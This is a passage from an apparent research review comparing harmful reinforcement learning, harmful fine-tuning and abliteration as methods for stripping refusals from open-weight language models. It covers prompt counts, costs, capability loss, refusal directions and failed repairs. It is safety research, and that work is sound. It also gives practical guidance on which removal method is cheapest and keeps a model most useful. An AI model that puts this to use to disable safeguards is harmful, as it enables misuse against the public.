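| GPT-OSS-20B, one prompt | 93.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, larger set | 91.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, one prompt | 83.9% | 54.6% |
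| Gemma-2-9B, larger set | 98.2% | 42.3% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, one prompt appeared to work as well as the larger set when judged by compliance rate, but its StrongREJECT score was 15 points lower. For Gemma-2-9B, the larger set removed more refusals but produced answers that scored worse. The compliance rate is the better measure of whether the safeguards survived, and by that measure they did not. The StrongREJECT score is more informative about how useful the answers might be.

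Neither evaluator checks whether the answers are correct. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a later paper by the GRP-Obliteration study's lead author, repeats the attack on a version of Qwen3-14B that had been prepared to give false answers once its refusals were gone. In the most intensive attack, the model earned an average reward of 0.854 out of 1, yet a separate judge found a fatal error in more than half of its answers. The same judge found such errors in 7% to 8% of the unprepared model's answers. Russinovich also falsified details in 24 top-scoring answers to another safety test, which grades against a rubric, and none of them lost a mark.

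### What the count of prompts leaves out

A supervised training example supplies one answer, but in GRPO a single prompt can yield any number of answers, since each round produces a new group. For instance, a run with ten answers in each of 50 rounds would train the model on 500 graded answers from one prompt. Russinovich and colleagues do not report how many answers their models generated in total, so their result is little guide to how much computing the attack took.

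The grader also supplies information that the prompt does not. Russinovich and colleagues used a large commercial model from OpenAI, which could already distinguish refusals, evasive answers and detailed answers. Its scores pass some of that knowledge to the model being trained. Liu and colleagues, who used 64 prompts, relied on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, as the grader. The attack therefore requires a capable grader, but many people can get access to one.

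The prompt mainly gives the model an occasion to refuse or comply. For an attacker, the difference between one prompt and 64 hardly matters, because researchers have published collections of hundreds of harmful requests. It matters more to a hosted training service that screens customers' uploads. A rule that looks for large numbers of harmful prompts would miss a job with only one, and a filter tuned to catch weapons or violence might miss a mild request about disinformation. The service could notice more from the repeated scoring of answers to the same request than from the prompt file.

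### A weaker result in an image model

Russinovich and colleagues also tried the method on a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 that other researchers had trained to avoid harmful pictures. They used 200 prompts about sexual content, and the share of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%. Ten prompts had a similar effect. Image quality barely changed on 1,000 ordinary captions.

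The effect spread less than it had in the language models. Harmful images in the two other categories tested, violence and disturbing content, showed smaller and less consistent increases. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model has broad knowledge behind a general tendency to refuse, so removing that tendency exposes all the knowledge at once. An image generator may never have learned to draw some kinds of harmful picture well, and its safety training may have suppressed particular concepts. An attacker would then have to teach it the missing content one category at a time.

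This experiment is weaker evidence than the ones on text. The safety-trained generator already produced harmful images for more than half of the sexual prompts, so there was less protection to remove. ImageGuard was both grader and evaluator, so some of the increase could come from images that it wrongly judges harmful.

### Later replications and larger models

Other teams have since found that harmful RL works. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) used it on models from two families, and both came close to the maximum harmfulness rating on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. In *Fool's Gold*, the undefended Qwen3-14B again stopped refusing. Huang and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-OSS-20B through a hosted training service. These models are no larger than those in the original studies.

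The main result for a larger model comes from OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with a reward for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It has about six times as many parameters as the largest model that Russinovich and colleagues attacked.

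Wallace and colleagues do not say how many prompts they used, and they worked with the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Their study assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. It shows that safeguards in a model of this size can fail under harmful RL, but not whether ten prompts, or one, would be enough.

The fifteen models in the GRP-Obliteration study include five pairs in which a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model is matched with a 14-billion-parameter model of the same type. After the one-prompt attack, the larger model in every pair scored as more harmful on four of the five tests, including StrongREJECT. On the fifth, Sorry-Bench, the larger model scored higher in three pairs and lower in two. These results show no sign that extra size protects a model, and the larger models may have given fuller answers once they stopped refusing.

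That comparison covers only a doubling in size. The open-weight models closest to the commercial frontier are far bigger. Russinovich lists GLM-5.2 at 753 billion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion, which is 140 times the size of GPT-OSS-20B. Sampling answers from such a model takes much more computing, and its developer may have trained it to refuse so consistently that a single prompt rarely produces an answer worth reinforcing. However, the safeguards of the smaller models were general enough for one prompt to undo them, and these studies contain no evidence that developers build the safeguards of larger models on a different principle. It would be reasonable to plan on the attack working at that scale, but the number of prompts it would need is unknown.

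### What the researchers released

The preprint by Liu and colleagues links to their code, but they said they would not release the trained models. The abstract of the conference version, published in July 2026, no longer includes the link. Russinovich and colleagues described their method in detail but kept their code private, offering access on request for legitimate research. Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level account and withheld the altered weights. They reasoned that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk from such a general description.

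Withholding the code probably does little more than delay a competent attacker, since GRPO is a public algorithm with public implementations. Withholding the altered models does more to prevent misuse, because anyone who can run a model could use them without training anything. Even so, Russinovich reports that versions of popular open-weight models with their refusals edited out appear online within days of almost every release.

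## Harmful RL compared with supervised training and weight editing

Researchers often describe harmful RL as more efficient than harmful SFT. "More efficient" can mean that a method needs fewer harmful requests, fewer supplied harmful answers, fewer generated and graded answers, less computing time, or less money, or that the model keeps more of its ordinary abilities. RL needs no supplied answers, and in most comparisons it does less damage to the model's other abilities. But it has to generate far more text than SFT, and no study shows that it costs less.

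Abliteration, an alternative method, requires no training. It averages the model's internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and treats the difference between the two averages as a direction linked to refusal. It then edits the weights so that the model no longer produces activations along that direction.

| What the attacker needs | Harmful SFT | Harmful RL | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
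| Harmful requests | As few as 10 | As few as 1 | A set, plus harmless requests for contrast |
| Harmful answers to copy | One per request | None | None |
| Answers to generate and score | None | Tens of thousands or more, where reported | A few, to check for refusals |
| Access | Training on chosen answers | Training with a chosen reward | The weights themselves |

The figures in the first row come from different models and tests, so they do not show that RL needs only a tenth as much data as SFT. Russinovich and colleagues showed that one prompt can be enough for RL, but they compared their attack only with abliteration and TwinBreak, a method that removes parameters linked to safety. They did not try SFT, so their result leaves open whether it could work with one answer.

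### The same 64 prompts

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the same 64 requests for both methods. For SFT, an existing model without safeguards wrote the training answers. The table shows the results on HEx-PHI, where only a rating of 5 out of 5 counts as a success.

| Model | Success, SFT | Success, RL | Average rating, SFT | Average rating, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79.3% | 94.7% | 4.75 | 4.93 |
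| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 96.0% | 4.80 | 4.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7% | 92.3% | 4.62 | 4.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.7% | 93.3% | 4.77 | 4.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 89.7% | 4.71 | 4.83 |

RL had a higher success rate for every model here and on AdvBench, by 2 to 18 percentage points. The average ratings are much closer because an answer rated 4 counts as a failure in the success rate but barely lowers the average.

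The two measures together also limit how many answers could have been refusals. After SFT, 20.7% of Llama-3-8B's answers scored below 5, and the average score was 0.25 below 5. If all of those answers had scored 4, they would account for 0.207 of that shortfall, leaving about 0.043. An outright refusal scores 1, three points less than a 4, so at most about 1.5% of the answers could have been refusals. The same calculation gives less than 5% for each of the other models, so SFT had removed outright refusal almost as completely as RL.

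The remaining difference was in how fully the models complied. Liu and colleagues observed that the supervised models often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, while the RL models treated harmful requests as routine questions. This difference matters to an attacker, but it is smaller than one would expect from the success rates.

The evaluation also favoured RL. The grader and the evaluator used the same five-level scale, so RL trained each model directly towards the evaluator's definition of success. The supervised models copied another model's answers. If some of those answers deserved only a 4, a supervised model that copied them perfectly would still have failed the test.

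Liu and colleagues tuned their SFT baseline on Llama-3-8B and stopped both SFT and RL where harmfulness peaked. Success rates on HEx-PHI ranged from 9% to 75% across the SFT settings they tried, so a careless choice could have made SFT look almost useless. There is some doubt about their final choice, because the 79.3% in the main results is higher than any of the tuning results and comes from a longer run than the one they marked as best.

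Attacks that change only the prompt require no training. Liu and colleagues tried four on Llama-3-8B, and the best succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 84.3% for SFT and 96.9% for RL, on average across the two collections. But prompt attacks have to disguise each request, which is unnecessary with a retrained model.

### Similar computing time

Feng and colleagues matched the two methods by computing time instead of data. On two H200 processors, RL took 50 minutes for Qwen2.5-7B and SFT took 45. For Qwen2.5-3B, RL took 40 minutes and SFT took 30. Both methods took 55 minutes for Ministral-8B. They ran SFT at three strengths because its results depend so much on how strongly it changes the model. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects.

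| Training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT requests | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 57.2% |
| SFT, gentle | 30.0% | 87.6% | 70.8% | 57.1% |
| SFT, medium | 65.5% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 49.6% |
| SFT, strong | 68.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 45.8% |
| RL | 78.6% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 57.1% |

Of the methods compared, RL removed the most safety, and it barely reduced the models' abilities. For each of the three models, the RL version was the most harmful on both collections of requests, according to both evaluators. Feng and colleagues report that RL still struck a better balance between removing safety and preserving ability when they used LoRA, a technique that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

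The size of RL's lead is much less certain. On HarmBench requests, the main evaluator, a classifier, classified 45.0% of the RL model's answers as harmful and 44.0% of those from the strongest SFT model, which is effectively a tie. The second evaluator, a large language model, rated how useful the answers were for the harmful purpose and gave the same two models averages of 9.0 and 7.0 out of 10. These results differ too much for both to be accurate measures of how harmful the answers were, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

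The two methods also used different amounts of data. The main text describes both as using the same dataset, but an appendix lists 15,000 request-answer pairs for SFT and 4,000 requests for RL. RL's result is more impressive given that it used fewer requests. The difference also complicates the comparison of side effects, since a model that copies more answers has more opportunity to pick up their style and faults.

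Feng and colleagues tested SFT at three strengths. Between gentle and medium training, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers more than doubled and its GSM8K score fell by 54 points. They tested nothing in between, so the table doesn't show how much ability the model has to lose for SFT to reach a given level of harm.

SFT can remove much of a model's protection with little loss of capability, as it did with Ministral-8B. Gentle SFT raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 20.1% to 69.0%, while its GSM8K score went from 73.0% to 74.2%. The model lost about three points on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. RL did better, with 83.7% harmful answers and no loss on either mathematics test.

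### How much damage supervised training does

The largest side effects appear in a study that found almost no difference in harm. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, applied harmful RL, harmful SFT and abliteration to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They largely followed the design of Liu and colleagues, with 64 requests from AIR-Bench, a grader based on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. After any of the three attacks, both models averaged roughly 4.6 to 5.0 out of 5 for harmfulness. Their ordinary abilities differed enormously:

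| Model and method | GSM8K | Coding (HumanEval) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 71.3% | 85.4% | 68.9% |
| After RL | 69.4% | 84.1% | 66.8% |
| After abliteration | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.5% |
| After SFT | 9.1% | 34.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 84.6% | 68.3% | 60.3% |
| After RL | 81.5% | 68.9% | 60.9% |
| After abliteration | 84.2% | 66.5% | 60.9% |
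| After SFT | 0.7% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Harmful SFT does not always reduce a model's accuracy as much as it did in the table above. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B by SFT on 64 requests from AIR-Bench, and its average accuracy on three tests, including GSM8K, went from 87.9% to 87.7%. A fall of 62 points on GSM8K, as in the table, would alone have lowered that average by about 21 points.

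Both teams used the same model and the same number of requests, so the damage must depend on how each team ran SFT, including the answers they gave the model to copy. Kabir and Tiganj do not report their SFT settings. A model that scores zero on coding and below 1% on school mathematics represents SFT poorly, because an attacker who tested it would notice the damage and try again. Their study shows that SFT can severely damage a model's abilities, but not how much of that damage is unavoidable.

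Liu and colleagues trained five models by SFT. Average accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points in the two ordinary Llama models, hardly changed in the two Qwen models, and rose by 8.5 points in the DeepSeek model, almost exactly as much as it did after RL. SFT, like RL, hardly changed the ratings of open-ended conversations. In three of the five models, then, SFT caused no loss of accuracy that RL could have avoided.

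Some of the measured damage may also reflect a change in how the models answer rather than a loss of ability. After SFT, Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 81.3% to 51.6%, but its score on the harder problems of MATH-500 fell only from 29.4% to 28.4%. Feng and colleagues' medium setting gave a similar pattern, with 33.2% on school problems and 61.0% on hard ones. A model that solves most of the hard problems can still do arithmetic, but it may have learned to skip its working or to present answers in a form that the scoring program misses. This explanation does not fit Kabir and Tiganj's models, which failed on the hard problems as well.

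A larger study supports the same conclusion. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters on 51 harmful requests with answers. The models' scores on multiple-choice biology questions barely changed, but a judge typically rated their written answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than before. The drop was smaller in larger models. Comparing methods only on multiple-choice tests would therefore miss much of the damage SFT does, and comparing them on small models would exaggerate the damage to large ones.

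RL can also damage a model's general abilities. With the settings Liu and colleagues eventually chose, Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 80.9%. More aggressive RL training lowered this to 54.9%, while the attack success rate stayed at 97%. In a still more aggressive run, both accuracy and attack success dropped to zero. RL's good record on utility therefore comes from well-chosen runs, and some of the SFT runs they were compared with were much less well chosen.

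In all three studies that ran both RL and SFT, RL preserved at least about as much of the model's ordinary ability in nearly every comparison, and often far more. Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. SFT trains a model to reproduce text that someone else wrote, including its length, vocabulary and format. RL reinforces answers that the model already gives in its own style, so it is less likely to change anything besides whether the model complies. By their measure, SFT shifted Llama-3-8B's predictions on ordinary tasks by 0.13, and RL shifted them by 0.02.

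### How little data supervised training needs

Both RL and SFT can remove safeguards with little data. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023, and newer studies have found little improvement. Before safeguard removal, most of the models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. Afterward, compliance reached as much as 95%, and the 51 examples worked on models of every size they tried.

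Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has removed the safeguards of a model with 405 billion parameters, more than three times the size of gpt-oss-120b, the largest model in the published experiments on harmful RL. The evidence that safeguards fail in very large open-weight models is therefore better for SFT than for RL.

Supervised attacks can also work when harmful examples are a minority of the training data. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a supervised attack used 400 conversations. Whenever at least 80 of the 400 were harmful, every model tested scored between 0.66 and 0.87 out of 1 on StrongREJECT. These scores are rough because the test had only 40 requests. Some of the models had received extra safety training that resisted abliteration, but SFT removed that protection too.

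SFT can weaken a model's safeguards without training it on harmful answers. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 13 open-weight models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, with the answers altered in a way meant to disrupt refusals. The share of HEx-PHI requests that GPT-OSS-20B handled safely fell from 99% to 46%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 92% to 39%, compared with 79% after fine-tuning on harmless data without the alteration. Three commercial models also became less safe after training on a larger set of altered examples.

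This weakens the claim that only RL lets an attacker avoid having to find harmful answers. But the harmless examples left much more protection in place. GPT-OSS-20B still handled 43% of AdvBench requests safely, whereas it complied with 94% of them after one-prompt RL in the experiments by Russinovich and colleagues. The two studies used different evaluators, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it. Guo and colleagues also did not try to preserve the models' usefulness, so their result is little evidence of whether an attacker would want their models.

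The need for harmful answers is a minor obstacle for anyone with open weights. Liu and colleagues had an existing model write theirs, and public safety datasets contain thousands more.

### Computing time and money

Harmful RL uses few prompts but many answers. The settings that Liu and colleagues report imply that, with the same 64 requests, RL used about 25,600 graded answers for Llama-3-8B and about 205,000 for Qwen3-8B, which had stronger safeguards and so took eight times as many. The supervised run needed 64 answers.

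Huang and colleagues timed RL in their own test system, which mixed harmful requests with game-like tasks. The recorded steps add up to 215.5 seconds. Updating the weights, which SFT also has to do, took 103.1 seconds, generating answers took 51.6, and calculating the probabilities that the algorithm compares took 60.8. RL therefore took about twice as long as the update alone, not counting any separate time for grading.

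Comparing training runs of similar length, as in the experiments by Feng and colleagues, can obscure how little computing SFT needs. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 harmful examples took 62 seconds on four H200 processors, or about 4 processor-minutes, while Feng and colleagues' RL run on the same model used 100. The ratio of about 24 to 1 is only a rough guide because the two runs did not aim for the same level of harm, but it does show that an attacker in a hurry would have no reason to choose RL.

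SFT is also cheaper, going by the few published prices. Huang and colleagues removed a model's safeguards by RL through the Tinker service for as little as $20, while the ten-example SFT attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The models, services and years differ, and Huang and colleagues did not price a supervised attack on Tinker, so nobody has properly measured the cost ratio. For most risk assessments, the difference matters less than the fact that both sums are too small to deter an attacker.

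The price covers only the final run. Russinovich and colleagues tuned their settings for each family of models, and Liu and colleagues ran many trials of both methods. Failed attempts, and the skill needed to diagnose them, could easily cost an attacker more than the successful run, but none of these studies measures that cost.

### Abliteration as a baseline

Abliteration is a harder baseline for RL to beat than SFT is when the aim is to remove refusals from an open-weight model while keeping it useful. It requires no training, no grader and no harmful answers. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, it raised Llama-3-8B's StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.76. Dombrowski and colleagues found that abliterated models answered harmless trivia questions about as well as the originals, while their fine-tuned models did worse.

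Russinovich and colleagues conclude that RL beats it. They multiplied each model's attack success rate by the share of its original utility that it kept, and averaged the result. One-prompt RL scored 79%, RL on a larger set of prompts 81%, abliteration 69% and TwinBreak 58%. RL also gave more consistent results from one model to the next. Their detailed figures for GPT-OSS-20B are more mixed:

| Test | One-prompt RL | Abliteration |
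|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 93% | 70% |
| AdvBench | 94% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 96% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 91% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 46% | 18% |

Abliteration did slightly better on three tests and much worse on the other two, Sorry-Bench and StrongREJECT. Sorry-Bench covers many mild kinds of request, such as unqualified legal or medical advice, and the abliterated model may have kept refusing some of those. Its low StrongREJECT score suggests that many of its answers were vague. On six tests of ordinary ability, both versions averaged 59%, about the same as the unmodified model.

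The comparison may also understate what abliteration can achieve. Russinovich and colleagues tuned RL for each model family, but they downloaded abliterated models published by other people, who may have used different versions of the technique or settled for a quick result. This is a reasonable way to compare RL with what an attacker can already download, but a weaker test of abliteration itself. Tuning both methods could shrink the ten-point difference in the average.

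In Kabir and Tiganj's experiments, neither RL nor abliteration consistently preserved more of a model's original scores. RL left Qwen2.5-7B close to its original scores on nearly everything, while abliteration lowered its accuracy at recognising toxic statements from 83.4% to 68.4%. RL did more damage than abliteration to Llama-3.1-8B. It cut the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 55.0% to 45.0%, and on a test of social bias from 64.1% to 49.1%. Abliteration cut these scores only to 50.8% and 62.1%. RL's reputation for leaving a model unharmed depends partly on which abilities researchers test.

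Abliteration has two limits. It needs direct access to the weights, so a customer cannot use it on a hosted model without downloading the model. It also depends on refusal being concentrated enough for a simple edit to remove. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites an experiment in which developers trained models to give longer, more detailed refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more tokens. Abliteration's success rate fell from 70–80% to under 10%. RL does not target one direction chosen in advance, so there is no reason to assume that the same training would stop it.

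### Which advantage holds up

The best-supported advantage of RL over ordinary harmful SFT is that nobody has to supply harmful answers. This follows from how the method works, and every successful experiment confirms it. RL also has a better record on utility, but its advantage ranges from nothing to more than 80 points on a single test, depending largely on how well the researchers ran SFT. The evidence consistently indicates that RL produces more harmful models, but in the comparison with matched prompts, the difference was mostly between nearly full and full compliance. No study supports the claim that RL saves computing time or money.

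RL therefore adds less danger than its success rates suggest when someone already has a model's weights, because SFT and abliteration remove refusals quickly and cheaply. It adds more when those methods are unavailable or the developer has specifically defended against them. If a hosted service accepts only prompts and a grader, users can't abliterate the model or train it to copy harmful answers, but they can still run harmful RL. Developers who test a model's safeguards only against SFT and abliteration will not find out whether those safeguards withstand harmful RL.

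## What changes inside the model, and whether it can be repaired

The effect of Russinovich and colleagues' one-prompt attack spread well beyond disinformation, and Kabir and Tiganj found a similar spread from eight requests. They trained each version of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on one category of requests, such as deception or security risks, and tested it on 16 categories. The average harmfulness rating was about 4.6 out of 5, and only slightly higher in the category used for training. The versions trained on privacy requests were the main exception.

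### One refusal behaviour for every subject

Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the loss of refusals spreads from one subject to others because all subjects share a general refusal behaviour. They compare removing it to flipping a switch. If they are right, the attacker's prompts do not have to cover the subjects that the attacker cares about.

Measurements inside models support this account. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developer also released copies saved during training. It compared internal directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. By the end of pre-training, the directions that separate moral from neutral text had a cosine of 0.999 with their final pre-training form. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pre-trained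 model. Post-training had evidently added refusal as something largely new, alongside an existing moral understanding.

Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero, while its moral judgement score went from 0.75 to 0.73. The starting refusal rate was low, so the experiment is a weak test of what happens in a model that refuses reliably. *HARC* (2026) also treats harm recognition and refusal as separate directions, reports the same structure in five model families, and proposes tying recognition more closely to refusal. It found that a model can still register harmful content while answering a request that it failed to refuse.

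In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for where the link between recognition and refusal fails. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, which raised its attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. The refusal signal still grew through the later layers of the damaged model, but the compliance signal grew more and exceeded it.

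Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But a model calculates its next word directly from the last layer, so copying that layer would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had begun. The surviving refusal signal is better evidence that the model had not forgotten how to refuse. That evidence comes from harmless supervised training, though, and harmful RL may work differently.

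How far harmful answering spreads to other requests also depends on what the reward covers. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for harmful answers to requests worded in one particular style, and penalised harmful answers to the same requests in plain wording. The model's rate of harmful answers to test requests in the rewarded style rose from 8% to 82%, but it still refused nearly all the plain ones. A reward that treats two cases differently can therefore make refusal conditional. Ordinary harmful RL includes no such penalty, so nothing in the training preserves refusal elsewhere. Because refusal can depend on wording, good behaviour on a standard list of plainly worded requests doesn't prove that a model of unknown origin has intact safeguards.

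### Lower harm ratings after one-prompt training

Russinovich and colleagues found that Gemma3-12B recognised harm less well after harmful RL, which suggests that the training does more than break the link between recognising harm and refusing. They asked the model to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from Sorry-Bench from 0 to 9, before and after training on the one disinformation prompt. Each rating was an average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. The mean fell from 7.97 to 5.96. The rating went down for 93% of the requests and up for 3%, with no obvious concentration in one category.

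Russinovich and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack changed the model's general notion of harmfulness, not only its tendency to refuse. The altered model rated the requests as less harmful, but its average rating was still in the upper half of the scale.

They also examined the activation directions linked to refusal in Gemma2-9B, using a set of four directions instead of the single one that abliteration removes. After the one-prompt attack, this set had rotated by an average of 29.2 degrees, where 0 would mean no change and 90 would mean no overlap. To see whether the rotation mattered, they intervened on the directions while the model answered 42 harmful requests:

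| Intervention | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove the original model's refusal directions | 28.6% |
| Remove the attacked model's refusal directions | 61.9% |
| Replace the original directions with the attacked model's | 47.6% |

Removing the attacked model's directions reduced refusal less than removing the original ones, and substituting them only partly restored refusal. The two sets of directions overlap but are not interchangeable. The partial recovery, from 28.6% to 47.6%, is the weakest of these findings because it amounts to eight requests.

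Russinovich and colleagues call the 29-degree rotation significant, but it is small compared with the nearly 90 degrees expected between two unrelated sets of directions in a network of this size, so most of the original structure survived. Any further training probably causes some rotation. In OLMo-3, ordinary supervised fine-tuning rotated the moral directions by about 40 degrees, and a simple classifier could still read moral content from the model's activations perfectly. The study does not include a version of Gemma2-9B trained on a harmless reward, which would show how much of the 29-degree rotation is related to safety.

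### Models that comply but still recognise harm

Kabir and Tiganj reached nearly the opposite conclusion about harm recognition. They asked their altered models to audit requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI without answering them, judging how far each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the RL-trained models gave almost the same judgements as the originals, even about requests they readily answered. The SFT-trained models' judgements collapsed. Abliteration had little effect on Llama's judgements and a moderate effect on Qwen's.

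The researchers then tested whether this recognition could influence behaviour. They gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench, once directly and once with an instruction to first consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model and attack | Asked directly | Told to reflect first |
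|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 4.99 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 4.98 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The unmodified Qwen model averaged 1.04 on AdvBench, so the instruction undid almost nine tenths of the effect of RL. Llama recovered less, with an average of 2.56. If all its answers had scored either 1 or 5, that average would mean 39% of them were still fully harmful.

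Internal comparisons fit this pattern. Activations in the RL-trained models stayed closer to those of the original models than activations in the SFT-trained models did, and differed from them mainly in the later layers. Liu and colleagues measured how far each attack shifted Llama-3-8B's predictions on harmful requests and got 0.03 for RL and 0.18 for SFT. Removing refusal took only a small average change, as one would expect if most of the difference lies in how an answer opens.

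The comparison with SFT is less convincing than the result for RL. The SFT-trained models are the same ones that had lost most of their ability in mathematics, coding and following instructions, and the Llama version also scored only 11.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, down from 37.3%. The audit was a multiple-choice test and the reflection test depended on following an instruction, so a badly damaged model could fail both without having lost its knowledge of harm in particular. A fairer test would use SFT-trained models that kept their abilities, such as the Qwen models trained by Liu and colleagues.

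### Why the two studies disagree

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the conflict. Russinovich and colleagues asked the model only to rate harmfulness. Kabir and Tiganj told the model that it was auditing requests on behalf of a safety-aligned assistant and must not answer them. Since a reminder about safety was enough to make their RL-trained models refuse again, an audit that begins with such a reminder may partly restore the judgement it is meant to measure. A model can also correctly report what a safe assistant would do, but give a lower harmfulness rating when asked for its own judgement.

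The requests also differed. Sorry-Bench includes many mild ones, which leave more room for a rating to change, while AdvBench and HEx-PHI consist mostly of blatantly harmful ones.

Differences between model families may matter as much. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3 responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm, and that about three quarters of what drove it lay outside the model's moral directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on broader moral content. Training against refusal may disturb moral judgement more in models where the two overlap more. Kabir and Tiganj's results are consistent with this. After RL, accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 70.8% to 62.1% in Llama but stayed at about 72% in Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison did not include either Gemma model, so it is unknown which pattern they follow.

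One study also trained on a single prompt repeatedly, while the other used 64 prompts, and repeating one request might distort a model's ratings more. The graders seem a less likely cause, because both gave low scores to refusals and neither rewarded the model for misjudging harm. Neither team tested the other's models with its own questions, which would be an easy way to resolve the disagreement. The evidence so far supports only the claim that a model keeps at least a good part of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones after harmful RL.

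### When reminders fail

A model that recognises harm does not always go back to refusing. Before applying their harmful reward, Khursheed and colleagues trained some copies of GPT-OSS-20B to follow a constitution, a short document of rules including one against helping with serious harm. This slowed the attack but did not stop it. Halfway through the attack, these copies gave harmful answers to 60% of the test requests in the rewarded style, compared with 82% for the model without the extra training. By the end, the difference had almost disappeared.

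The researchers then reminded the trained copies of their constitution, either in the instructions or at the start of the written reasoning. Neither reminder brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level. The models had retained the rules, but in 92% of the harmful answers, the reasoning contained an argument that the rules did not cover the request, for example because the crime was not violent. Without constitution training, the figure was 34%.

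The most likely reason this result differs from Kabir and Tiganj's is that GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. RL reinforced whatever reasoning came before a rewarded answer, including excuses. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are older chat models that normally answer directly, so the reward had not shaped how they respond when told to reflect. Reblitz-Richardson also found that GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning could lead it to refuse or comply. The unusual wording of the requests may also have contributed by making the harm less obvious. Either way, the reflection test's success on two chat models is weak evidence that it will work on current reasoning models.

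A more basic limit is that a reminder works as a safeguard only if someone other than the attacker controls the instructions. A company hosting the model could add one to every request, but an attacker running the model on their own computer would leave it out.

### Reversing the reward

Repair also has limited use, because a person who removed a model's safeguards on purpose will not restore them, and anyone else can usually go back to the original model. It is useful mainly to a company that wants to keep the benefits of further training that has weakened the model's refusals. Repair also gives some indication of how deep the damage goes.

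Liu and colleagues attempted a repair by training on the same 64 requests with the scores reversed, so that refusals earned the most. They applied this training to Llama-3-8B after the attack and to a DeepSeek model that had never had dedicated safety training.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Conversation rating before | Conversation rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, not attacked | 29.1% | 0.4% | 7.22 | 6.39 |
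| Llama-3-8B after harmful RL | 96.9% | 96.5% | 7.73 | 2.73 |

Training with the reversed reward taught the DeepSeek model to refuse, with modest side effects. On the attacked Llama model, the same training ruined its ordinary conversations and left the attack success rate almost unchanged.

Liu and colleagues report that Llama's average harmfulness rating after the repair was 4.67 out of 5, which is inconsistent with a success rate of 96.5%. If 96.5% of the answers had earned a 5, the average would be at least 4.86, even if all the others had earned a 1. Either one of the figures is wrong or they describe different sets of answers. An average of 4.67 would put the success rate between 67% and 92%. The repair failed by any of these figures, but perhaps less completely than if the rate were 96.5%.

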